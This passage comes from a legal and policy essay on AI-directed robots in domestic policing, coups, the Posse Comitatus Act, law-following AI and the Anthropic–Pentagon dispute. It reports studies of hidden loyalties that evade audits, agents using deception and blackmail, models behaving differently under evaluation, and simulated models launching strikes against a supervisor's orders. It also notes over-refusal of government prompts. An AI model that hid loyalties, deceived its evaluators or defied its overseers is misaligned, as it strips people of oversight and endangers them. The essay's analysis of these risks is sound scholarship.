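Use of force is harder to assess, because courts judge police force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, and a robot may be there without an officer. A judge could consider the decision to deploy the robot, what its supervisor saw, or how it was likely to behave in a crowd. The first approach has the advantage of examining a decision that a person definitely made, but courts have not settled on any of the three.

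In *Bissonette v. Haig*, residents of Wounded Knee argued that the use of the military in violation of the Posse Comitatus Act had made their confinement in the village an unreasonable seizure. The Eighth Circuit agreed that such a claim was possible. In a passage that Nunn quotes, the court warned against leaving constitutional rights to people "who are not trained to uphold these rights". The Supreme Court lacked a quorum when the case reached it, so the ruling stood but set no national precedent. Even where the right is clear, winning damages from federal officers for violating it has become very difficult.

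### The Pentagon's weapons directive

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, would cover the Army's armed robot, but not unarmed machines or those used by Homeland Security or city police. It requires users of autonomous weapons to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Soldiers at home work under separate rules for the use of force, so the directive is a poor guide to what a robot may do at a protest.

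The directive is also a policy, which the department can rewrite without asking Congress. *All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post on Astral Codex Ten, argues that it imposes no meaningful constraint, both for that reason and because the department decides what counts as an "appropriate" level of human judgement. This goes a little too far, since the required reviews can delay or stop a bad weapon. But a protester could not easily enforce the directive in court.

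The Pentagon has still not published the update that the White House ordered in June 2026. The order also requires annual reviews after that, according to CSIS. Senator Ruben Gallego's office says the order was meant to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Hegseth how the department would manage the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. According to his office's summary, he wanted to protect American troops, allied forces and civilians in host countries.

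### The military exclusion in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever operates them. This exemption depends on the purpose of the use, while coverage under the Posse Comitatus Act depends first on which force is involved. A contractor's robot that polices a protest is not covered by the American statute, but in Europe it would come under the AI Act.

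The EU AI Act exempts military systems only when they are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its preamble explains that if somebody uses such a system for law enforcement or public security, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use. For example, if Italian soldiers in a railway station used a robot that recognises faces to catch thieves, the Act would apply even though soldiers were operating it. The Act allows live face recognition in public places for law enforcement only in narrow circumstances, such as preventing a terrorist attack or finding a suspect in certain serious crimes, and normally only after a judge or independent authority has approved it.

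A government could try to avoid these rules by describing the patrol as national security, which would be plausible for a counterterrorism mission such as France's Sentinelle. The EU's Court of Justice held in *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case about telephone and internet records, that a government cannot escape EU law just by invoking national security. But the AI Act explicitly excludes national security, and the Court has not yet decided how far that exclusion covers soldiers on a street patrol.

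## What is lost when the forces cannot refuse?

As robots take over more guard and patrol work, fewer people will be in a position to refuse an unlawful order. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain the danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They are mainly concerned with coups, meaning illegal seizures of power, including those by leaders who already hold office. Their argument about armed forces has four premises:

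1. A ruler needs many people to use force against a population.
2. Those people can refuse.
3. Advanced AI could replace them.
4. Whoever controls the replacements could make them loyal to one person or a small group.

If all four are true, one person could use force against a country without persuading anyone to help. The argument also applies to smaller abuses, such as an illegal order to clear a peaceful protest.

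Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, but how many soldiers a ruler needs is less clear. Forethought cites a 1967 coup in Dahomey (now Benin) by 60 soldiers and a 1981 coup in Ghana by ten. These groups succeeded because the rest of the army stood aside, so they still depended on the decisions of thousands of others.

The second premise is true, although refusal does not always work. Reluctant troops helped defeat President Yoon in Seoul, but China's leaders had time to replace the general who refused them in 1989.

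The third premise is a prediction. Davidson and his colleagues have in mind AI that outperforms the best human experts and controls robots able to do everything a soldier does, and no such force exists yet.

The fourth premise is the most original. The three researchers don't expect machines to be loyal to one person by default, because legislators and the public will want them to follow the law. But a head of state who commands the armed forces has a respectable reason to demand obedience. In one of their scenarios, a military rushes robots into service during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority. The robots then carry out some illegal orders.

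A government might be able to use robots unlawfully without designing them to put the president above the law. In Los Angeles, the Pentagon told soldiers that they could lawfully control crowds around federal property, and a judge later disagreed. A robot that followed the law as its commanders explained it would have done what the soldiers did.

Dario Amodei makes a similar argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he published in January 2026, when Anthropic, the AI company he runs, had a Pentagon contract. He thinks that today's autocracies can be only so repressive because they rely on human helpers, and there are limits to what most people will do. He also warns that democracies could get around their own safeguards because AI tools need so few people to operate them. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few people will have their "fingers on the button". That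 March, according to Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026), he said that one leader could in theory command ten million drones.

### Open and hidden loyalty

An AI system has singular loyalty if it obeys one person or small group even against the law. This loyalty can be public knowledge. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson imagines a president who argues that military AI should obviously obey the commander-in-chief, since no drone has ever checked whether an order was legal before carrying it out. Davidson thinks such obedience would defeat the purpose of the US Constitution, which divides control of the military, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it.

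If the machines were openly built to be loyal to the president, legislators, judges and officers could object before they entered service. The president would have to win that argument, but wouldn't have to deceive anyone.

A system with a hidden loyalty appears to serve the law or its official commanders but secretly serves someone else, such as the head of the company that built it. In a scenario Forethought describes, a chief executive tells the company's AI systems to build this loyalty into the next generation, and each generation passes it on until a system that has it controls weapons.

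Anyone who builds a secret loyalty into an AI system risks exposure. Davidson points out that investigators might discover the loyalty years later with a test that did not exist when the company trained the system. Current tests can miss such loyalties, though. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small AI models to secretly favour one politician. Questioning the models revealed nothing unless the auditors already knew who the politician was, but screening the training data did expose the planted examples.

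In domestic deployments, open loyalty seems the more likely danger. A president already commands the armed forces and can ask for obedient machines in the name of discipline, whereas a company would have to hide its plan from its customers, its auditors and most of its staff.

### A simple illustration

Suppose each of *n* people can stop an order, and each does so independently with probability *p*. The probability that nobody stops it, and the order goes through, is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 2% value of *p* in the table is only an illustration, because nobody knows how likely a soldier is to refuse.

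| Who receives the order | What it takes to stop it | Chance that it goes through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people who decide independently | One refusal | 13% |
| Five people who decide independently | One refusal | 90% |
| 100 people who decide independently | Five refusals | 95% |
| 100 copies of one AI model that always decide alike | A refusal by the model | 98% |

Cutting the force from 100 people to five removes most of the protection only if every soldier has a veto, which is rarely true. A commander can send one objector home and carry on with the other 99. If stopping the order takes five refusals, the order goes through 95% of the time even with 100 people, so a large force of soldiers who decide independently offers little protection.

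Soldiers don't decide independently, however. If the first person to refuse always led four others to refuse, the chance that the order was carried out would fall back to 13%. Obedience also spreads, since a soldier who has watched 50 others climb into the trucks may find it harder to stay behind. The outcome may therefore depend less on the number of soldiers than on whether they can see what the others are doing.

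Copies of one AI model start with the same dispositions, so they would act alike even without influencing each other. If the model has a 2% chance of refusing an order, the order has a 98% chance of being carried out, whether the force has 100 robots or 100,000. Real copies would differ a little, since each robot would see a different part of the street.

A commander could also test an illegal order privately on one copy of the system and reword it until the copy complied, whereas a human battalion would learn of the order as soon as it was tested on them. Forethought suggests that a ruler with powerful AI advisers might search for legal arguments that would persuade military systems to join a coup.

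The same uniformity would be an advantage if the model reliably refused unlawful orders, because a ruler could not search the army for a more willing unit, as China's leaders did in 1989. This advantage depends on whether anyone can build such a model and keep the ruler from replacing it.

### Delay, leaks and fear

Soldiers can obstruct an order without refusing it. In Seoul, Colonel Kim delayed the helicopters just by asking what the flights were for. An automated flight-control system might also have required a stated purpose, but it would probably have accepted whatever someone entered.

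When an operation involves hundreds of soldiers, any of them, or their friends and families, might also call a journalist or a member of parliament. Even an hour's warning could let lawyers reach a judge or lawmakers reach their chamber. Soldiers can also testify afterwards. Much of what is known about Yoon's orders comes from officers who received them.

A leader's fear of disobedience may matter more than any of this, though it is hard to measure. That fear seems to have helped prevent shooting in Leipzig in 1989, and a leader who was certain the forces would obey would not have it. Its loss might not cause much visible violence. In the AXRP interview, Davidson expects that a president with loyal machines would ignore the courts and legislature more and more, make protesters go home with drones, and use no more force than necessary.

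Soldiers can also respond to a crisis that nobody foresaw. Davidson imagines California declaring independence illegally but with wide public support. Human soldiers would have to decide what to do at the time, whereas an automated army would act on dispositions it was given years earlier by designers who may never have considered the question. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, points out that the United States began with an illegal rebellion, and Davidson accepts that the letter of the law perhaps should not always decide such a crisis.

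Rulers also need cooperation after they take power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually gave way to a more democratic one because so much of society was unhappy with it. If AI could also do the work of civil servants and factory workers, strikes would lose much of their force. The new ruler could even replace the people who had supported the coup.

### When software directs soldiers

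Human members of an AI-directed force can still refuse orders, but they may not recognize the ones they would want to refuse. An AI system might tell one soldier to lock a side door, another to park a truck across an alley and a third to detain a woman in a grey coat. Each task looks ordinary, though together they may trap a peaceful crowd. Human commanders have always divided up plans this way, but they need staff officers who understand the whole plan, and one of those officers might object. If software does the planning, perhaps only the person who set its goal knows what the tasks are for.

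American law makes this worse by excusing soldiers who obey an unlawful order they understandably mistook for a lawful one. A soldier who sees less of the plan therefore has a better excuse for obeying and weaker grounds for refusing.

It is also uncertain whether software can give a military order. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, ask whether an AI system with a physical body could give one to a human combatant. Article 90 of the American military code makes it a crime to disobey a superior commissioned officer, and software has no commission. But a colonel could presumably solve that problem by ordering her soldiers to follow the system's instructions.

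Surveillance could weaken refusal even in a force made up entirely of human soldiers. Amodei worries that powerful AI could read a population's communications and detect pockets of disloyalty before they grow. A government could use the same method on its own troops and transfer the likely objectors before it gave any order. American commanders have already moved officers who objected to the Los Angeles mission, but they had to wait for those officers to speak up.

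On the other hand, soldiers may trust a machine less than they trust their sergeant. If a machine ordered them to detain someone and gave no explanation, some of them might become suspicious. Their suspicion would help only if they could get an answer from someone who knew the purpose of the order.

### Engineers and suppliers

The power to refuse might pass to the people who build and maintain the machines. A robotic force needs engineers, technicians, parts and software updates, and a supplier can turn down a whole programme, which no individual soldier can do. In February 2026, Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's contract language because the wording did too little to prevent the use of Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). Engineers may also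 reveal a plot. Davidson thinks a company could not tell its whole staff about a planned coup and expect them to keep quiet.

Refusal by engineers and suppliers is a real obstacle to building a force loyal to one leader, but a weaker one to using a force that already exists. An engineer usually has to decide long before anyone gives an unlawful order, knowing only that the machine could be misused. Once the army has the robots, they can operate for a night without the manufacturer's help. If the supplier withheld updates, the fleet would deteriorate over weeks or months, but Yoon needed only a few hours.

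A government can also go to another supplier. Fortune reported that the Pentagon had contracts with Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI too, and Amodei accepted that the department could choose contractors who shared its views. Nonzero's *Dario Amodei Isn't the Hero We Need* points out that Amodei does not oppose fully autonomous weapons in principle, but thinks they are not yet reliable enough and need proper safeguards. A supplier who objects for these reasons may agree to supply such weapons once they work better.

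### Records and panic

Machines could provide better evidence than soldiers do. After the martial law attempt in Seoul, two generals gave conflicting accounts of a phone call, and people still dispute whether anyone ordered the shooting at Kent State. A robot could record video and log every instruction with the time it arrived, and it would have no career or other interest to protect by lying.

A record is useful to a court only if someone outside the chain of command can get it. The government that gave the order may also own the servers, and could delete or classify the files. A soldier, by contrast, can decide to speak to a reporter against her commander's wishes. Records are also most useful at a trial, and a successful coup is unlikely to lead to one.

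The argument that robots wouldn't panic is harder to answer. The soldiers at Kent State may have fired out of fear, but a robot doesn't need to shoot to save itself. It could wait until someone attacked, or let the crowd destroy it. In cases like Kent State, where nobody seems to have planned the killing, robots might well have saved lives.

But a government could get much of this benefit while keeping humans who can refuse. Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons should be compared with remotely controlled weapons, which also keep soldiers out of danger. An operator in a van has little reason to panic and can still refuse to fire. Remote control needs more staff, and a crowd or an enemy may jam the signal, but these problems are much less pressing at a protest than in a war.

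A machine that feels no fear can still make sudden mistakes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes experiments in which language models played military or foreign policy officials in simulated crises. Rivera and colleagues tested five models in 2024 and found that all of them escalated, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models in 2025, and some launched nuclear strikes in violation of a supervisor's commands. Today's models are much more capable, and a simulated war is a poor guide to crowd control. Still, the experiments are a reason not to assume that a machine without fear will be restrained, or that it will disobey only when it should.

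### Obedient soldiers

A sceptic could reply that people committed history's worst atrocities without robots. Human soldiers did the killing at My Lai and in Beijing. If rulers can usually find enough people willing to kill, replacing them with machines might change little.

This is a good reason not to romanticize soldiers, and it suggests that the loss would be smallest in countries whose rulers already have carefully chosen, loyal forces. But obedience was not complete even at My Lai. War on the Rocks recounts how Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, saw the killing from the air, landed several times to help the villagers and challenged Calley directly. The massacre would have been worse without him and his crew. Thompson was not in Calley's platoon and had no order to refuse, but he was there and could see what was happening. A force of identical machines would be unlikely to include anyone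 like him.

Rulers also have to select people willing to carry out repression, reward them and keep them away from those who might change their minds. The effort this takes limits how many people a government can repress and for how long, even when it doesn't prevent a particular massacre.

### How close is full replacement?

The most common-sense objection is that nobody is close to having a robot army. Robots can't yet make an ordinary arrest, and 20 robotic guard posts might still need 35 to 50 people. Davidson adds that a future military would probably use hundreds of AI systems for different kinds of equipment, which would make it hard to give them all the same hidden loyalty. Asked how likely an AI-enabled coup is in the United States, he suggested about 10%, but called the number "very made up".

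The Pentagon's intentions are unclear. Its spokesman said in February 2026 that it did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement. But Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a Pentagon memo from that January apparently dropped a requirement that operators be able to exercise judgement, although the public directive on autonomous weapons still contains one.

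A coup does not require replacing all soldiers with machines, which may be far off. A government could leave soldiers to guard bases and fill sandbags, and use machines only for the few tasks that soldiers were most likely to refuse. Davidson estimates that 10% of an automated force could be enough if it were loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing in a crisis.

Something similar could happen if the other 90% were people. In Seoul, soldiers helped save the National Assembly by moving slowly. If a few hundred capable machines had been clearing the chamber, the soldiers' slowness would have made no difference, and they would have had to fight the machines to stop them.

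## Can refusal be built into AI systems or into the contracts that supply them?

If machines sent to clear a parliament refused the order, they would be no threat to it. Developers can try to train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, and suppliers can provide the systems under contracts that bar the army from using them for certain purposes. AI companies have tried both, mostly with language models rather than armed robots. In 2026 the Pentagon treated one company's contract conditions as a risk to national security.

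### Law-following AI

Law-following AI would refuse instructions to break the law, whoever gives them. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea for AI agents that can do computer work as well as human experts. It starts from the law of agency, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf. An employee who commits a crime on the boss's orders is still guilty, which makes it harder for bosses to get others to break the law for them. AI systems that served their owners regardless of the law, which the paper calls "AI henchmen", would remove that difficulty.

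According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), the proposal would also impose legal duties directly on AI systems without giving them rights, and a government would need certification that a system follows the law before using it in high-risk work. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) likewise calls for proof that agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before they receive any government power.

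An early post by O'Keefe on the proposal, *Law-Following AI 1*, describes a system that complies with "some defined set" of laws, reads them as a lawyer would and treats them as if they applied to a person. In the discussion of the post, he called following all laws both hard and unnecessary. For a force deployed at home, the set would presumably include the Posse Comitatus Act, the criminal law and the Constitution's limits on searches and force.

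The Posse Comitatus Act fits this scheme badly. It punishes the official who uses the army, so a robot designed only to avoid committing crimes itself would have no grounds under the Act to refuse. It would also have to be designed to refuse to help other people break the law. The Act covers only willful use, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that concepts such as intent are hard to apply to AI systems. A simpler rule would be for the robot to refuse any unlawful deployment, regardless of anyone's intent.

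An AI system would often be unsure whether an order is lawful. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* lists as an open question how a system should decide whether an act is likely to be illegal. One approach is to compare the expected harm of obeying with that of refusing. Let *p* be the probability that an order is unlawful, *H* the harm from obeying an unlawful order, and *C* the harm from refusing a lawful one. Refusing does less expected harm when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *H*).

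If wrongly obeying is nine times as bad as wrongly refusing, an AI system should refuse any order with more than a 10% chance of being unlawful. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it should refuse only when that chance exceeds 50%. American military law in effect sets a much higher threshold for soldiers, who can safely refuse only patently illegal orders. To set a machine's threshold this way, somebody still has to decide how bad each mistake is.

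Grimal and Pollard propose that machines refuse more orders than soldiers may. Under their "robot rules of engagement", the machine would keep checking its target and whether the expected harm was proportionate, using a separate system for each determination. It would also look for signs that a commander was acting out of revenge or self-preservation, and could reject even a lawful order on that ground. They compare this to an anti-stall system, which lowers an aircraft's nose when the pilot makes a dangerous mistake. The comparison also shows the risk, since a faulty anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's entire 737 Max fleet, as their footnote mentions. Their tests come from the law of war, so a machine at a protest would need different ones.

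Refusal can come from a check outside the model instead of from the model's training. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering each AI system to a responsible person or organization and checking its acts against legal rules while it runs. Inspectors could probably examine such a check more easily than a model's trained tendency to refuse. But the government would probably write the rules for an army's systems, and it could write them to permit an unlawful act.

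### Developers' published rules

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models absolutely forbids them to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society, its armed forces or its economy. Anthropic shares Forethought's worry that AI could replace the people whose refusal might stop a coup. The constitution compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and the rule applies even to requests from Anthropic. In less extreme cases, Claude has to judge whether power is legitimate, for example by considering whether courts and elections can still check it.

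The constitution also forbids Claude to sabotage its work or secretly hold back effort, as the soldiers in the Seoul convenience store did, so Claude may refuse only openly. This makes the model easier to trust, but a plotter learns immediately from an open refusal that someone or something else will have to do the job. The constitution covers Anthropic's general models, but the company also trains specialized models that do not fully fit it, so a military version might behave differently.

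The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec are less specific about coups. They rule out using the company's models for persecution, for mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic processes. An order to break up a lawful protest would seem to fall under the last of these.

It is much less clear how models would respond to a real order of this kind. Forethought considers current ways of measuring lawfulness in government systems insufficient. Hernandez Delgado cites a 2025 experiment by Anthropic researchers in which AI agents resorted to deception and blackmail, often despite explicit prohibitions, and earlier work in which models changed their behaviour when they recognized an evaluation. The danger is "performative compliance", in which a system passes legal tests but breaks the law once oversight weakens. These experiments used older models and did not involve military orders to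 use force. They are a reason to distrust good test results but don't show how often a current model would help a plotter.

### An order to clear a protest

Suppose a president invokes the Insurrection Act, proclaims that a crowd in the square outside a federal building is obstructing federal law, and orders the crowd to go home within an hour. The governor denies that anyone is obstructing the law and sues. About 2,000 people are there with a city permit, and 12 of them have chained themselves to a side door. An Army headquarters orders the AI system, which controls 40 robots, to clear the square.

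| What the system would have to know | Where it might look | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the order and the proclamation are genuine | Military messages and official publications | Someone could forge or alter a message |
| Whether the protesters are obstructing federal law in the way the Act requires | Cameras, police reports and the proclamation | The president's account may be false, and courts disagree about how far to defer to it |
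| Whether a judge has blocked the deployment | Court records | A military network may not be connected to them, and an appeals court may suspend the ruling within days |
| Whether people heard the warning and had time to leave | Loudspeaker logs and cameras | Noise may drown out the warning, and a crowd may block its own exits |
| Whom it may move, and with how much force | The rules for the use of force | The rules assume a soldier's judgement about each person |

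The second question is the hardest. The Act's broadest trigger might cover the 12 people at the door, but their conduct probably does not justify removing the other 1,988. The system would have an hour to decide a question that would take judges days or months. It would also depend on its commanders for much of its information, so an official who wanted the square cleared could tell it that the crowd was armed.

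The system could refuse to spray people who were leaving or had no way out, because that would be wrong whether or not the proclamation was valid. It could also offer to clear only the side door. For both robots and soldiers, refusals based on what they would do to people are more workable than refusals based on who had authority to send them.

But a narrow rule of this kind would leave a large gap. Forty robots could form a line and walk slowly forward until everyone had gone home, without hurting anybody. If the proclamation was unlawful, the president would still have used the Army to break up a lawful protest.

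### Wrongful refusals and unelected developers

A machine that refuses too readily can also endanger people's rights. In Little Rock in 1957, a system that gave much weight to the governor's objections might have refused to protect the nine Black students. If every robot in a force ran the same model, they could all mistakenly refuse to act during a real insurrection.

Government users have already had a mild version of this problem. In 2025 the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used an ordinary commercial version of Claude that refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

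A developer could reduce the risk of wrongful refusals by keeping the list of forbidden acts short. Forethought suggests, as a minimum, that government systems should not help anyone undermine the constitutional order, though it admits this would be hard to assess. An army that kept enough human units could also send them when its machines wrongly refused. The response would be slower, and the decision would return to people, who can also refuse.

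Another objection is that a company's engineers have no democratic mandate to decide which of a president's orders an army may carry out. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that this is a reason to train AI on law, which comes from a political process, rather than on values a developer has chosen. Hernandez Delgado replies that laws can lag behind society or reflect the biases of dominant groups. A machine that follows only the letter of the law may also find a way around its purpose, and following the spirit of the law still requires moral judgements.

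O'Keefe's answer works well where the law is settled. An engineer who trains a robot not to kill peaceful protesters is imposing a rule that legislators and courts already accept. The answer works less well when a proclamation is disputed, because someone at the company would have to choose between competing interpretations or set the threshold for refusal. A legislature could make those choices instead.

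Finally, an owner with enough control over a model may be able to retrain it so that it stops refusing.

### The Anthropic dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Neither would clearly have covered a robot that clears a protest with an irritant spray. The dispute therefore tells us more about whether a supplier can impose conditions at all than about whether these two would protect protesters.

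Amodei doubted the reliability of autonomous weapons, and he also argued that existing law was not written for the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier if it wanted one.

The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the armed forces operate. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to "unelected tech executives" having a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said in a court declaration that the company's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. He also feared that Anthropic might disable its software, because one of its executives had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding,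 and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the government acted that the company did not object to that use.

Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system. This is a general statement of the Pentagon's strongest point. An officer can hardly plan an operation around a company's interpretation of its contract. But this is mainly a reason to buy from another supplier, and Anthropic never disputed that the Pentagon could do that.

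On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would declare it a "supply chain risk" or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth then formally designated it a risk under two different statutes, which is why two courts have ruled on the dispute.

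In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticizing it, and she set aside the designation under the first statute, which concerns sabotage and subversion by an "adversary". She noted that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model after delivery. The restrictions were only written terms, so the company could not have used them to stop an operation.

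The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. The second statute is broader, and the majority held that it covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, even with good motives. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the judges answered Anthropic's point about access by noting that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes their worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations.

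Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the statute required deception or subversion and did not cover a company's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. In its petition for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic likewise argues that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The majority's reading seems very broad, since nearly every software company changes how its product behaves between versions.

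On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court to hear the case. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the full court will probably agree to hear it. Meanwhile, the second designation remains in force.

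### OpenAI's Posse Comitatus clause

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day the government cut off Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces part of the text, which allows the Pentagon to use the company's models for "all lawful purposes", with some limits. One limit bars their use for domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law".

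Read literally, the clause forbids only what the law already forbids. If the president invoked the Insurrection Act, soldiers could use OpenAI's models to police a protest, because that Act is "other applicable law". The clause would not stop National Guard members under a governor's command either, because the Posse Comitatus Act doesn't bind them. Where the law is in dispute, as with the president's claimed power to guard federal property, the Pentagon would probably follow its own lawyers' interpretation.

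Astral Codex Ten makes the same criticism of the contract's terms on surveillance and weapons. For example, federal agencies can legally buy much of the data that companies hold on Americans, and AI could search all of it for signs of disloyalty. OpenAI responded to such criticism on 2 March with new terms that prohibit deliberate tracking of Americans, including with purchased data. These terms seem to go beyond existing law, though words such as "deliberate" are somewhat open to interpretation. OpenAI has not published a comparable addition on law enforcement, such as a flat ban.

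OpenAI is also confident that the contract will hold if the government changes the rules, because the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today". The published text gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but not for the Posse Comitatus Act. A national security lawyer consulted for the Astral Codex Ten essay found OpenAI's interpretation highly unusual. Even if OpenAI is right, the government could still reinterpret a law without changing its wording. The Justice Department did this with the Act in its August 2026 memo on border arrests, which widened what soldiers may do.

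The clause adds an enforcer besides federal prosecutors, because OpenAI could end its contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. But OpenAI would first have to learn about the breach, which might be classified, and be willing to lose the business, and the deployment might be over by then.

OpenAI puts more weight on technical safeguards than on contract clauses. It runs the models in the cloud rather than on drones or robots, operates its own filters, and plans to involve staff with security clearances. *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) quotes Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, describing the Pentagon's position as "build the model however you want, refuse whatever requests you want", provided that the company did not try to govern military operations through usage policies. She added that technical controls are often more reliable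 than contract clauses.

Mulligan is probably right about that, since a filter can block a request on the night of a protest, while a lawsuit or a cancelled contract comes later. But keeping the models in the cloud is weak protection because, as Astral Codex Ten points out, a model in a data centre can steer a distant drone just as a human pilot can. The essay's legal expert also doubted that the Pentagon would give OpenAI's staff a meaningful role in sensitive operations. OpenAI has published too little about its filters for outsiders to know whether they would block an order that the Pentagon considered lawful.

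If they did, OpenAI would have the kind of veto Hegseth refused to allow Anthropic. The appeals court's reasoning covers anyone who might alter a product, including through training, so that it fails to work. Unless the full court overturns the ruling, a future defense secretary could cite it against a company whose models refused to help clear a square.

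## Which legal changes would make the limits hold without human refusal?

A statute would bind the Pentagon no matter who built the machines, whereas a supplier's conditions apply only while the Pentagon keeps buying from that supplier. Most of the statutes reformers have proposed would clarify when a president may send troops. Fewer would cover robots, and hardly any would add a check to replace people's ability to refuse an order.

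### A clearer rule on sending troops

A president can now choose among the Insurrection Act, the National Guard statutes and a claimed constitutional power. McCord (2026), in *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work*, calls these authorities outdated and open to abuse. She proposes a single modern statute with enforceable limits and judicial review.

A single statute with one definition of "executing the laws" would help in court. In *Trump v. Illinois*, the administration relied on a different meaning of the phrase for each of two statutes, which a single definition would prevent. The statute could also specify how far judges should defer to the president, which courts now have to work out from an 1827 case about a militiaman who disobeyed orders.

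Judicial review also has to be quick. The Ninth Circuit ruled on the Los Angeles federalization 16 months after the soldiers arrived. A time limit on deployments would help, because the president would need someone else's agreement to extend them. In 2024 a group convened by the American Law Institute recommended that deployments under the Insurrection Act end within 30 days unless Congress renews them. Such a limit would have prevented something like Belgium's six-year street patrols, but it would not have stopped President Yoon's martial law in Seoul, which lasted only six hours.

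Nunn, who wrote his proposal for the Brennan Center, would narrow the Insurrection Act's triggers and specify what a president may do once one of them applies. He describes his changes to the Posse Comitatus Act in more detail:

- The Act would cover Guard members who carry out missions for the president under Title 32. It would also cover the District of Columbia's Guard, unless Congress gave the city's mayor control of it.
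- Congress would delete the exception for uses that the Constitution authorizes, or list exactly what it covers.
- The Act would cover "direct or indirect support" to law enforcement, so the military could help police only where Congress had explicitly allowed it.
- Courts would exclude evidence obtained through a violation, and injured people could sue for damages.

The House included the rule on evidence in its defence bills in 2021 and 2022, but negotiators removed it both times.

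The right to sue would matter most when a robot commits the violation, since there may be no person with the intent that a criminal conviction requires. As Nunn describes it, victims would sue soldiers who acted against orders, and the Defense Department when soldiers followed orders. A robot that detains someone without being ordered to fits neither case, so Congress would have to make the department liable for whatever its machines do.

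### Wording that reaches a robot

Nunn's proposal does not mention robots, but Congress could define "any part of the Army" to include equipment and software that the Army owns, controls or directs. That would defeat the argument from the Wounded Knee cases that the Act concerns only personnel.

It would not stop the Army from lending a robot to civilian police, because section 272 of Title 10 already authorizes loans of equipment. Nunn's proposed ban on indirect support has the same gap, since it exempts support that Congress has explicitly authorized. It would be better to change section 275, which keeps members of the armed forces from taking a direct part in searches and arrests. Congress could extend it to military machines that choose their own actions, so that police could still borrow a truck but not a robot that decides whom to stop.

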